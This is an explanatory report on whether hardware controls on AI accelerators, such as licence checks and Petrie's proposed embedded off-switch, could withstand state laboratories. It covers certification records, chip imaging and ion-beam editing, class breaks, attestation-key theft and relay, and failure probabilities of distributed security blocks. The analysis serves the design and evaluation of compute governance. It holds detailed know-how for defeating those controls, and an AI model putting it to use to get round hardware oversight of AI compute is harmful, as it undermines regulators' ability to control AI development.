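| Titan (2021) | NXP chips, including the one in Google's key | Common Criteria | About 10 years | NinjaLab |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon security chips and TPMs | Common Criteria, up to EAL6+ | 14 years | NinjaLab |

University researchers and a small company found these flaws, not the laboratories that had certified the chips. But this list is weak evidence of how often certification works, because a weakness that a laboratory finds in time never becomes a public failure. The attacks were also harder to develop than some on uncertified hardware. Roche needed two years and specialist skills, whereas a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for several attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

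### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure the value of certification across all of Common Criteria. They collected 1,631 current and 3,725 expired certificates and wrote software to match the product names to entries in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. In a sample they checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

The software found at least one vulnerability in 362 of the products, or about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public by that date, although vendors may have fixed some of them in the certified versions.

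Products with higher ratings tended to have somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but not noticeably fewer. EAL had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.28 with their severity, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlations for the vulnerability rating were slightly stronger, at −0.08 and −0.34. These figures don't show that evaluation reduced severity, since vendors may seek high ratings mainly for simpler products.

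The study is a weak test of tamper resistance because these statistics exclude smart cards. The database listed only two vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, ROCA and the Titan flaw. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smart-card industry does not use the database as its main place to report flaws. Most of the remaining vulnerabilities were ordinary software mistakes, similar in kind to those in open-source programs.

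They also found 25 cases in which a vendor updated a certificate after a vulnerability had appeared. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were public before certification. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. This might satisfy an honest user, but an owner trying to escape a rule would switch the feature on.

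### Why has nobody broken a level 4 device?

The best evidence that certification predicts tamper resistance comes from devices certified at level 4, the highest FIPS level. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but they note that researchers had broken an older IBM device.

This record could reflect strong protection. Anderson's group tried and failed to defeat the hardware of IBM's 4758, which is better evidence of strong protection than a lack of reported attacks on a device that no skilled team has examined. But the group did find leaks through legitimate commands, which no enclosure prevents.

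It could also reflect secrecy. Neither company publishes much about its defences, and Petrie and Aarne suspect this is deliberate, because attackers generally have the advantage in hardware security. Infineon's library was secret too, and its flaws survived for years because few outsiders could examine it.

Lack of attention is probably also part of the explanation. Level 4 devices are specialised, expensive and usually in guarded rooms, so researchers have fewer chances to practise on them than on a YubiKey. Anyone who broke one to steal from a bank would have no reason to publish. The record makes a cheap, widely known attack unlikely, but it is weak evidence of what an attack would cost a well-funded owner. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

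### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers a particular configuration under particular assumptions. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, and a version of Windows whose EAL4 certificate assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". An AI chip certificate that assumed non-hostile users would be worthless under a mandate.

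Certified parts can also fail when a manufacturer combines them. The Athena smart card described in Minerva used a certified library with a secure set of functions that resisted side-channel attacks and a fast set that did not. The card's developers seem to have used the fast set by mistake.

A rating also becomes less reliable as attackers learn. Under ENISA's rules, evaluators eventually stop giving points for the work of inventing an attack, because others can reuse it. The same chip could therefore score lower a few years later. After EUCLEAK, some products certified by Germany's information security agency apparently had to be recertified with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

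Even the highest rating does not guarantee that a chip can resist a state. Suppose several kinds of expert spend months developing an attack with several rare machines, which scores 5 + 7 + 7 = 19 points. One expert can then repeat it in under a week with one such machine, which adds 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. The total of 33 is two points above the threshold for the highest rating, so a chip could be vulnerable to this attack and still qualify. The scoring system also treats the need for confidential designs as a serious obstacle, but a state might steal them or order a company to hand them over.

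### A standard for AI accelerators

None of the level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne counted was an AI accelerator, and they discuss adapting such protection to accelerators as future work. A lower-level certificate for the security processor inside a GPU would be of limited use to a regulator, because it could show that the processor handled keys properly without covering the licence check, the compute meter or the wires between them.

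*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. A standard modelled on FIPS 140 could turn that goal into requirements that chipmakers can design for and laboratories can test. But FIPS 140's strongest response to tampering is to erase secrets. A GPU can calculate without them, so an AI standard would also have to require that tampering disable the chip.

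A regulator would learn more about the cost of an attack from the Common Criteria points system. Europe already has a version for sealed equipment, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). Adapting it for a mandate would require evaluators to assume that the attacker knew the design, and to estimate the cost of defeating thousands of chips as well as one. The study in Huizenga's amendment would address the second point.

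The regulator would also have to decide who pays for the testing. Janovsky and colleagues point out that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. A chipmaker whose customers did not want the governance function would have little reason to choose the strictest laboratory. The regulator could hire the laboratories and pay for longer attacks, since an owner with thousands of GPUs could have the resources to keep trying for more than three months.

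## What can a state laboratory do to a modern chip?

Certification laboratories are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip. A government can take years, destroy as many copies as it needs and use equipment that costs millions of dollars, so its specialists can make full use of invasive attacks. They can use electron microscopes and X-rays to see how the circuits connect, lasers to read the signals inside a working chip, and ion beams to change the circuits.

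### Photographing a chip layer by layer

A modern processor has a layer of transistors at the bottom and often more than 15 layers of metal wiring above it. An electron microscope can show details a few nanometres across (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), but only at the surface. To see the whole circuit, a laboratory has to photograph one layer, remove it and photograph the next, which destroys the chip.

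Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuit designs. A laboratory usually dissolves the chip's plastic package in acid and may cut through one chip to measure the thickness of each layer. It then strips the layers from another copy by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. A microscope photographs each layer in overlapping tiles, and software joins them and identifies the wires and transistors. This produces a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Someone still has to work out what the gates do, for example which of them check a signature.

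In the 1990s the Cambridge team took two weeks to reconstruct Intel's 80386, which had about 275,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, nearly 300,000 times as many, and its features are much smaller. Karadağ and colleagues find that academic research is falling further behind the most advanced chips.

In 2023 Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well photographs could reveal small changes in chips of four generations, from 90 nm to 28 nm. They had both the chips and the original design files. One researcher secretly altered the files so that each chip appeared to have ten added or replaced logic cells, the small groups of transistors that carry out basic operations. The others removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and looked for differences:

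| Chip generation | Cells checked | Time to photograph | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The three changes the researchers missed were all replaced cells on the smallest chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on that chip, and that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results. The test was easier than recovering an unknown design, because the researchers only had to compare each cell with a file.

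The region checked on the 28 nm chip measured just under 1 mm². An H100 measures about 814 mm², so photographing a single layer at the same rate could take one microscope up to three and a half years. Forty microscopes could do it in about a month. Finer features would take longer, since halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. A state could afford this, but it might need to photograph only the small part of the chip that contains the security processor.

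Machine learning now automates much of the recognition of wires and transistors, which people once traced on printed photographs. It is hard to tell how well the published methods work on unfamiliar chips. Karadağ and colleagues tested all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had released, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. One machine-learning method for cleaning up images had to be retrained for every new set of images. Their literature search ended in December 2025, so it missed any research using the AI models of 2026. Government laboratories may also be ahead of the published work. Karadağ and colleagues say the cost of equipment and specialists concentrates practical use of these methods in national security and supply-chain inspection.

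### X-raying a chip

X-rays penetrate much further than electrons, so they can show buried wiring without removing the layers above it. But no X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest wires, so researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland instead use a technique called ptychography. They move the chip through an X-ray beam in small steps so that the illuminated spots overlap, and record how the chip scatters the X-rays at each step. A computer then calculates a three-dimensional structure that fits all the recordings.

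The institute uses a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very bright X-rays. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) write that their team started with an Intel processor that cost about $50 in a local shop. The X-rays could not pass sideways through a whole chip, so the team first had to cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). By 2019 the team had built an instrument that avoids this cutting by tilting the chip so that the beam passes through at an angle.

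| Year | X-ray source | Sample | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Swiss synchrotron | Cylinder cut from a 22 nm chip | 15 nm |
| 2019 | Swiss synchrotron | Region 40 µm wide in an uncut 16 nm chip | 19 nm |
| 2024 | Swiss synchrotron | Piece under 5 µm wide cut from a commercial chip | 4 nm |
| 2026 | Laboratory instrument in the US | Thinned 130 nm chip | 75–80 nm |

Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging at a resolution of 4 nm, which is fine enough to show the smallest connections in an advanced chip. But the team had to cut out a tiny sample with an ion beam.

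The 2019 scan took 60 hours to cover a region 40 µm across. Scanning a whole H100 at that rate would take about 4,400 years. Levi and Aeppli expect that brighter synchrotrons and better X-ray optics could one day provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If the speed rose in proportion, scanning the H100 would take about five months. Software can also save time. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* points out that chips follow strict design rules, so a program that has learned their regular patterns needs fewer measurements.

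A laboratory without a synchrotron can do much less. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt et al., 2022) describes an instrument that fits in an ordinary room. It fires electrons at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, producing X-rays a few micrometres from the wiring. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine et al., 2026) reports that a better detector cut the imaging time for one small region from about 240 hours to just over 10. The researchers calculated that two hours would have been enough for a comparable image. But the chip was still a 130 nm one, a generation from the early 2000s, and had been thinned to six layers.

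### Watching signals through the back

A laboratory can obtain a stored key by observing the chip while it uses the key. Photographs of the wiring do not reveal stored keys, as May pointed out about Clipper.

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared light through, so an infrared laser can reach the transistors from the back of the chip, where no wiring is in the way. Writing in 1996, Anderson and Kuhn describe an early version of this technique from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that the government had recently declassified. The laser produced small currents in the silicon, which let researchers work out whether individual transistors were on or off while the chip was running.

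The wavelength of the light limits how much detail this method can show. A microscope cannot separate points much closer together than half a wavelength, which for infrared light of 1,100 nm is 550 nm. Advanced chips have about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a spot that wide covers about 24 of them. A silicon lens pressed against the chip shortens the wavelength by a factor of about 3.5, which shrinks the spot to roughly 160 nm, enough to cover about two transistors. Signals from neighbouring transistors on a modern chip therefore blur together, but not so badly that the method is useless.

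An attestation key is an obvious target for an attacker who can read secrets out of a chip. A licence check that contains only a public key holds no secret to read, so the attacker has to change the circuit or make it malfunction.

### Editing circuits with an ion beam

A focused ion beam workstation, which Tarnovsky used to get past a TPM's protective mesh, can also rewire the circuits underneath. Anderson and Kuhn describe how an attacker could use one on a smart card to disconnect nearly all of the processor from its memory. The part still connected would step through the memory in order, and the attacker could read all of it with a single needle.

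The owner of an AI chip could use the same machine to disable a rule without learning any secret. If the licence check stops the chip by sending a signal along one wire, cutting that wire or connecting it to a fixed voltage could leave the chip permanently unlocked.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that editing a chip's circuits with an ion beam is becoming impractical. Chips from generations below 7 nm have features smaller than the resolution of gallium beams, the most common kind. Petrie also proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to change many places at once. Each block would check licences itself and control a small, essential operation, such as routing data left or right. Even 10,000 blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100.

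An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control, and a single mistake could ruin the chip. If disabling them took 5,000 edits of ten minutes each, one machine would need about 35 days of continuous work to unlock one chip.

The targets are larger than the generation names suggest, since a "7 nm" chip does not have wires 7 nm apart. Levi and Aeppli put the spacing in the most advanced processors at tens of nanometres. Helium and neon beams also focus more finely than gallium beams, and a state could buy machines that use them. However, no published work seems to show anyone editing a working AI chip with helium or neon beams.

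An attacker can also choose a larger target. Wires become wider and sparser towards the top of a chip, and signals that travel far often use these upper layers. If a GPU has only one security processor, that processor's decision might travel along such a wire, and a gallium beam would be precise enough to alter it. Petrie's design avoids this by placing each block's security transistors right beside the logic they control.

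The transistors are easier to reach from the back of the chip. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, so an attacker who removes the lid reaches the back first and can thin the silicon until the transistors are within range. Ansari sees a related weakness in Petrie's design, whose blocks are exposed across the whole chip with no single sealed boundary around them. Petrie suggests adding a sealed enclosure, or putting some blocks inside the stacks of memory chips next to the processor.

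Finally, a state may not have to search for the right place to cut, because the design files would show it. The state could steal those files or obtain them from a company under its control. According to The Intercept (2015), the US and British agencies that stole SIM card keys from Gemalto broke into its internal networks and tracked its employees online. Secrecy would not protect a chip whose design rival states had insisted on inspecting, because they would already have the files.

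The argument from size is therefore much stronger for Petrie's proposed chip than for GPUs already on sale. Small features make each edit slower and riskier, but a state can accept that if it has to make only one. Having to make thousands is a more serious obstacle. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, privately funded project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats an openly hostile state as a more ambitious test. Nobody appears to have built a chip with these blocks, so their resistance is untested.

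### Reading one chip and altering many

A laboratory has to read a design only once, because every chip of the same model has the same circuits. It can ruin a dozen copies in the process and still use what it learned on all the others. An edit with an ion beam changes only the chip under the beam, so a laboratory that wants to unlock 10,000 chips this way has to edit each one.

Each of Petrie's security blocks would have about 40,000 transistors and, at the H100's average density, occupy about 400 µm². That is a third of the area the Swiss team scanned in 60 hours, although imaging the finest wires would require better resolution than the team had. Reading one block might therefore take days or weeks, and the laboratory would then know what to expect in other blocks of the same design. But it would still have to disable thousands of them on every chip.

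Reading a chip becomes much more dangerous if it reveals a secret that all the chips share, or a mistake that software can exploit. Anderson's *Tamperproofing of Chip Cards*, from the mid-1990s, notes that reverse engineering can recover the contents of a chip's ROM. An AI chip's boot ROM may contain a flaw like the one in the Nintendo Switch, which could be exploited without a laboratory once somebody had found it. A state would probably gain more by using its microscopes to look for such a flaw than by editing chips one at a time. A chipmaker can reduce this risk by using different block designs on the same chip, as Petrie recommends, so that one mistake does not disable them all.

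### What is public about government laboratories

The best documentary evidence comes from files that Edward Snowden gave to The Intercept. They describe a secret annual conference sponsored by the CIA, where researchers discussed how to defeat the security of commercial electronics. Sandia's researchers presented work on Apple's phones and tablets there between 2010 and 2012.

One target was the Group ID, a key that Apple built into every processor of the same model and used to encrypt the devices' system software. Two presentations in 2011 covered extracting this key from the A4, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. One team measured the chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation during encryption. The other worked on extracting the key physically. EFF's *TCB Jamboree and Apple Vulnerability Targeting* (2015) lists a document entitled "Secure Key Extraction By Physical De Processing",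 which suggests that the physical method involved taking the chip apart.

According to the 2011 description, the researchers planned to extract the key from one A4 chip, use it to decrypt the chip's start-up software, and look for flaws that worked on every product with that chip. The documents do not show whether they succeeded. CIO's *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat Apple device security* also describes it as unclear whether the team measuring the chip's signals ever recovered the key. Researchers at the 2010 conference did claim that they could extract BitLocker's disk encryption keys from computers with TPMs.

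According to a leaked budget, one US intelligence project for defeating commercial security products had more than 200 staff and received $35 million in 2012. It planned to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. If its budget stayed the same, that would be about $700,000 per product, compared with $200,000 for Tarnovsky's work on one TPM. The project also attacked software and networks, so the amount it spent on opening chips is unknown.

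More recent US work is partly public. The laboratory X-ray instrument came from NIST and Sandia, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA also set up a programme called RAVEN to speed up the imaging of advanced chips. The instrument may have come out of RAVEN, but Nakamura and colleagues do not name the programme. The funding shows that US intelligence wanted a compact way to see inside chips. There are also defensive reasons to want one, such as checking that a foreign factory has not added a back door. In Germany, the Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the Bochum comparison of chips with their designs.

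There is much less evidence about China. Anderson wrote in the mid-1990s that the US and Chinese governments appeared to have the most experience of breaking chips. At the time, a company could set up a suitable laboratory for about $2 million, including a year's pay for five specialists. Anderson reported hearsay that Chinese government laboratories used simpler equipment and spent months on each chip instead of weeks. In the same text, he repeated a claim that Intel had reverse engineered the Clipper chip and that the results were classified. Intel may be the unnamed company in Anderson and Kuhn's later account.

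China now has its own synchrotrons and a large chip industry, whose factories need electron microscopes and ion beams to find manufacturing faults. The Chinese government can therefore probably use every method described here. This is an inference from the country's equipment and skills. No public document seems to show what a Chinese state laboratory has done to a modern chip.

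## When does breaking one chip break them all?

A state laboratory that can unlock one AI chip may still be unable to unlock ten thousand, depending on whether the work carries over from one chip to the next. A class break, once found, works on every device of the same kind with almost no further effort, while a per-device attack has to be repeated on each device.

The term "class break" comes from computer security, and Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, argues that more people should know it. In his example, a burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room, then publish the method for unskilled people to use. Insurers know a similar difference between burglaries, which hit a few houses a year, and floods, which hit the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Floods happen at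 random, but attackers deliberately look for class breaks.

### What an attack costs per chip

Suppose an owner wants to unlock N chips. Finding the attack costs F, and applying it to each chip costs m:

total cost = F + mN

cost per chip = F/N + m

The attack pays if the cost per chip is less than an unlocked chip is worth to the attacker. For illustration, let F be $50 million and the value of an unlocked chip $30,000:

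| Chips | Share of F per chip | Cost per chip if m = $100 | Cost per chip if m = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $500,100 | $550,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $50,100 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 | $55,000 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $600 | $50,500 |

The attack starts to pay at about 1,700 chips if m is $100, but if m is $50,000 it doesn't pay for any number of chips. If the first break were harder and F rose tenfold to $500 million, the $100 attack would no longer pay for an owner with 10,000 chips, but it would still pay for one with 100,000. If the first attacker publishes the method, F falls to almost nothing for everyone else.

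The value of an unlocked chip is the hardest figure to estimate. A company that could easily rent licensed chips would gain little from unlocking its own, while a state that could not buy advanced chips legally might value an unlocked one at far more than the market price.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) gives priority to attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, including some that require handling each device. Resetting a TPM, for example, takes so little time and money per computer that a company with 10,000 servers would find it nearly as useful as a class break.

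### What chips can share

Chips of the same model can have several things in common, and some are much more dangerous to lose than others. This table puts the worst first:

| What the chips share | Where an attacker could get it | What it opens | Work left on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global secret | Any one chip | Everything the secret protects | Often none |
| A signing key | The chipmaker or regulator | Every chip that trusts the key | Loading a signed file |
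| A boot ROM flaw | Study of one chip | Every chip with that ROM | From plugging in a cable to repeated fault injection |
| A firmware bug | Study of the firmware | Every chip that still accepts the faulty release | Usually running a program |
| A design file | The chipmaker, or publication | Nothing by itself | All of it |

Breaking one chip can break them all when the system relies on a global secret, because every customer receives a copy. Clipper's family key was a global secret, and HDCP's master table had much the same effect once it leaked. Freedom to Tinker reported that a single key from one HD DVD player program could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc that existed at the time. Anderson and Kuhn advised designers to avoid global secrets. Schneier (1998) similarly advises in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that someone who reverse-engineers a smart card should learn only the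 secrets in that card.

Giving each chip its own key therefore helps, but the software can undo that protection. In 2002 Peter Biddle argued that Palladium, Microsoft's planned security system for PCs, resisted "break once, run everywhere" attacks because each machine protected its secrets with its own key. Wagner (2002), in *Cryptogram*, replied that this resistance depended on the application. If a record company's program puts the same song on every machine, one successful attack is enough to release it.

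Secret Network, which relied on Intel's enclaves, gave every trusted machine the same secret seed, so breaking one machine could expose the seed for all of them, even though each processor had its own keys. *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* obtained the seeds for both the main network and the test network, and WireTap did the same on the test network years later. An AI chip mandate could create the same problem if, for example, every guarantee processor used one common key to communicate with the others.

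A signing key is as powerful as a global secret, but an attacker can't get it by opening chips and has to steal it from the company or agency that holds it. Petrie points out that an attacker could also recruit a chipmaker employee to add a back door or sign altered firmware.

Boot ROM flaws vary in how much work it takes to exploit them on each device. The Nintendo Switch's required little more than a cable, whereas the Xbox One's takes thousands of glitch attempts at each start-up.

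A firmware bug affects fewer chips if owners update their firmware, but owners trying to escape a rule won't update. An owner who never raises the chip's minimum version number can keep using a faulty release indefinitely. A class break can also come from the rule's own logic. If chips had no identity number, or one that was easy to change, a single genuine licence could run thousands of them.

A stolen design file reduces F, because the attacker no longer has to photograph the chip to find out how it works, but it does not change m. Publishing a design, as rival states would probably demand, is therefore less risky than it sounds, provided the design contains no mistake that software can exploit.

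### One stolen key vouching for many machines

An attestation key is unique to one chip, but any computer with a copy of the key can sign with it. Suppose a company extracts the key from one GPU and uses it to sign reports for 1,000 others running altered firmware. If the regulator checks only that the manufacturer certified the key, all 1,000 reports will pass. The company pays for only one extraction, so the cost per chip is close to zero.

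TEE.fail demonstrated this publicly with a bot that issued fake reports signed with one genuine Intel key. In November 2025 Intel added the key to its revocation list, the list of certificates that verifiers should reject. But the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older copy of the list, so it kept accepting the fakes. Any verifier that had not updated its list would have done the same. Intel also knew which key to revoke because the researchers had made their work public, which a company evading a mandate would not do.

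A regulator can look for stolen keys even if no one reports the theft. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that every report from Intel's enclaves includes an identifier for the processor that signed it. If the regulator kept a register of chips and accepted only one current report per identifier, a company with 1,000 GPUs would need 1,000 different keys, and the class break would become a per-device attack again. The regulator could also challenge all the registered chips at once and compare the response times at several landmark servers. If responses signed with one key appeared to come from two cities, someone must have copied the key.

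Such a register would not catch an owner who extracted a GPU's key and used it to sign false reports about that same GPU, since no identity would appear twice. The owner would, however, have to repeat the extraction for every chip. The register could also miss duplicates if privacy features hid which chip had signed each report. The flexHEG team has proposed anonymised location reports, and Ansari warns that such features trade off against the strength of verification.

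Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, so reports forged with the earlier identity stop passing. This is useful for recovering from a theft, but a regulator would have to cancel the old identity before registering the new one, or one machine could appear in the register as two.

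An attacker may not need to steal a key. The TEE.fail team showed this by relaying a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. *Proof of Cloud (2025)* observes that a standard enclave report certifies the processor model, its low-level software and what it started, but contains no evidence of where the machine is. The paper proposes getting that evidence from the server's other security hardware, with a candidate implementation on Google Cloud. A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to check that a processor is in the stated data centre. The forum post on physical integrity describes this as impractical at scale because someone has to verify each processor individually.

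### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's embedded off-switch is an attempt to design a chip that can't be broken cheaply. It relies on up to 10,000 separate security blocks instead of a single licence check in firmware.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does not do its part of the chip's work. Each block generates a random 128-bit number. An ordinary controller on the chip collects these numbers, and the owner sends them to the regulator. The regulator signs and returns a licence for each number. Each block checks the signature on its licence, adds the licence's amount to its allowance, and starts working. It subtracts one for every operation and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

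The chip stops by default because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip, which may be shielded and disconnected from the internet. The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing old licences. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. The chance that a new random number would match one already used is about 1 in 10²⁵.

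The blocks contain no secret in the main version of the design. The only key built into their wiring is the regulator's public key, so neither photographs nor side channels would help an owner sign a licence.

Petrie estimates a block's size from a published circuit that checks signatures with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, the circuit has about 36,000 transistors, and the other parts bring a block to just under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total.

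Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against side channels and glitches, as they do in smart cards and payment terminals. This doubt about the estimate is reasonable, but it isn't a serious objection to the design, because blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5% of the chip. The main version has no secret for a side channel to leak, but a glitch could make a block accept a false licence, so protection against glitches matters more.

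### Would the blocks fail independently?

Attackers usually have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw. Petrie argues that this design reverses the advantage, because an attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. Suppose an attack works on each block with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it works on all 1,000 blocks is:

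0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

An attack that almost always works on one block would unlock only about one chip in 23,000. This figure depends on three assumptions.

The first is that the attacker must defeat every block. Petrie writes this in one place but writes in another that a majority would be enough. If 501 of the 1,000 blocks were enough, an attacker with a 0.99 chance of defeating each one would be practically certain to succeed. About ten blocks would still be working, but the owner might be able to avoid the parts of the chip they control, since chipmakers already sell processors with faulty sections switched off. Petrie proposes checking the layout to ensure that every path through the chip passes several blocks. To stop the owner, the ten remaining blocks would then have to be where they could ruin any useful calculation.

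The calculation also allows the attacker only one attempt per block. If a voltage glitch failed on ten blocks, the attacker could try those ten again. After three rounds, the attacker would have a 99.9999% chance of having defeated any given block and a 99.9% chance of having defeated all 1,000. Petrie suggests adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance, and making the blocks run their checks at random times. These defences would have to stop the attacker from keeping earlier progress. The single-attempt assumption fits ion beam editing better, since a slip can ruin the chip.

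Independence is the most doubtful assumption. The blocks are copies of one circuit, so a mistake in the circuit would be in all of them. If c is the probability that they share a mistake an attacker can exploit, then:

chance that all blocks fail = c + (1 − c) × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

If c is just 1%, the answer is about 1%, more than 200 times the original figure. Increasing the number of blocks to 10,000 would not reduce it. The mistake could be a flaw in the signature check, a random number generator that an owner can predict, or a way to run AI software on parts of the chip that no block controls. An owner could exploit the last one with software alone.

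Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip. If three designs each had an independent 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the chance that all three did would be one in a million. In practice, the same engineers, design tools and factory might introduce related mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

Varying the block design has drawbacks. One alternative replaces the random numbers with a counter made of one-time fuses, which needs about 2,000 fuses per block for five years of daily licences. Another uses secret keys shared with the regulator, in case quantum computers can one day forge ordinary signatures. A third uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. These last two designs put secrets back on the chip. The secrets differ from block to block, so opening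 one chip would not unlock another. But the regulator would need a list of the secrets in every block of every chip, and anyone who stole it could unlock them all.

The third design may also be weaker than Petrie estimates. After five years of monthly licences, an owner could have seen half of a block's secret bits. Petrie calculates that guessing the missing 25 bits of a licence would take about a year at one guess per second. But an owner who got a new request after each wrong guess would sometimes be asked mostly for known bits. Each bit has a half chance of being known and, if not, a half chance of being guessed correctly, so the chance of getting all 50 bits right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million per attempt. At two seconds per attempt, that would take about 40 days on average.

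Adding more blocks does not protect against theft of the regulator's licensing key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, keeping the keys in certified security modules, and using a different key for each batch of chips. Using separate keys limits the damage from a theft, but not always by enough. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 10,000 chips, which is the scale of unlocking that Petrie's design is meant to prevent. Each new batch would also require a change to the patterns used to manufacture the chip, because the public key is part of the wiring.

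The regulator also has to avoid losing the key. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes the key harder to destroy but gives a thief more places to steal it from.

### Do invasive attacks scale?

Ansari argues that invasive attacks "do not scale", and that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. This claim can be checked using the cost model.

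Tarnovsky needed six or seven hours for each further TPM, which would cost roughly $650 at the rental price Anderson gives for an ion beam workstation. A modern GPU would be harder to edit than a 2010 TPM, and the rental price may not include a specialist's time. Even at ten times the cost, though, m would be $6,500, far below the $30,000 that each unlocked chip was worth in the example. It might therefore be worth editing thousands of GPUs if their licence check depends on one wire or one security processor.

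Ansari's claim holds up much better for the embedded off-switch. If unlocking a chip took 5,000 edits of ten minutes each, the machine time alone would cost about $83,000. If one edit in 1,000 ruined the chip, fewer than 1% of chips would survive all 5,000. Even if the laboratory abandoned each chip at the first mistake, it would spend about $2.5 million on machine time for every chip it unlocked, and ruin nearly 150 others. If only one edit in 10,000 ruined the chip, the cost would fall to about $108,000. These figures depend heavily on how many blocks the attacker has to disable, which nobody can test until somebody builds such a chip.

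Both calculations count laboratory work in m, the cost of attacking each chip. If a state instead used its laboratory to find a shared flaw that software could exploit, the work would count in F, the one-time cost, and invasive attacks would scale very well.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. An agent at the design company, the factory or the packaging plant could insert a back door into an entire production run. Petrie would look for one by taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. This should be easier if every chip has the back door, since any sample would contain it. But the inspectors would still have to recognise it, and the Bochum researchers missed some altered cells even with the original design files.

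## What can be repaired after a hardware root of trust is broken?

A chipmaker that finds a back door or a mistake in chips it has already sold can repair only the parts that can be updated. For example, Intel can update some parts of SGX as ordinary software and others as processor firmware, but it cannot alter the processor's logic.

| What failed | What the maker can do | What stays broken |
|---|---|---|
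| Firmware | Release a signed update | Chips whose owners refuse the update |
| One chip's attestation key | Revoke the key and issue a new one | The weakness that exposed the key |
| The key that signs firmware | Switch to a new key, if the boot ROM allows it | Chips that still accept the old key |
| Boot ROM | Sell corrected chips | Every chip already sold |
| Memory encryption | Sell corrected chips | Every chip already sold |

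### How a version number restores trust

A firmware update restores trust only if the chip also gets a new attestation key that its old firmware could never have calculated. An attacker who broke the old firmware may have copied the old key, and can reinstall that firmware because its signature is still genuine. AMD and Intel tie their attestation keys to a security version number, which they raise when they fix a security flaw.

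AMD's first enclaves lacked this protection. Shen and Qin explain that each processor had one permanent attestation key, and the firmware version was just an entry in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, extract the key and sign a report claiming any version.

In the current scheme, version numbers run from 0 to 255. The boot ROM starts with the secret seed in the chip's fuses, which counts as the value for version 255, and hashes it once for each step down:

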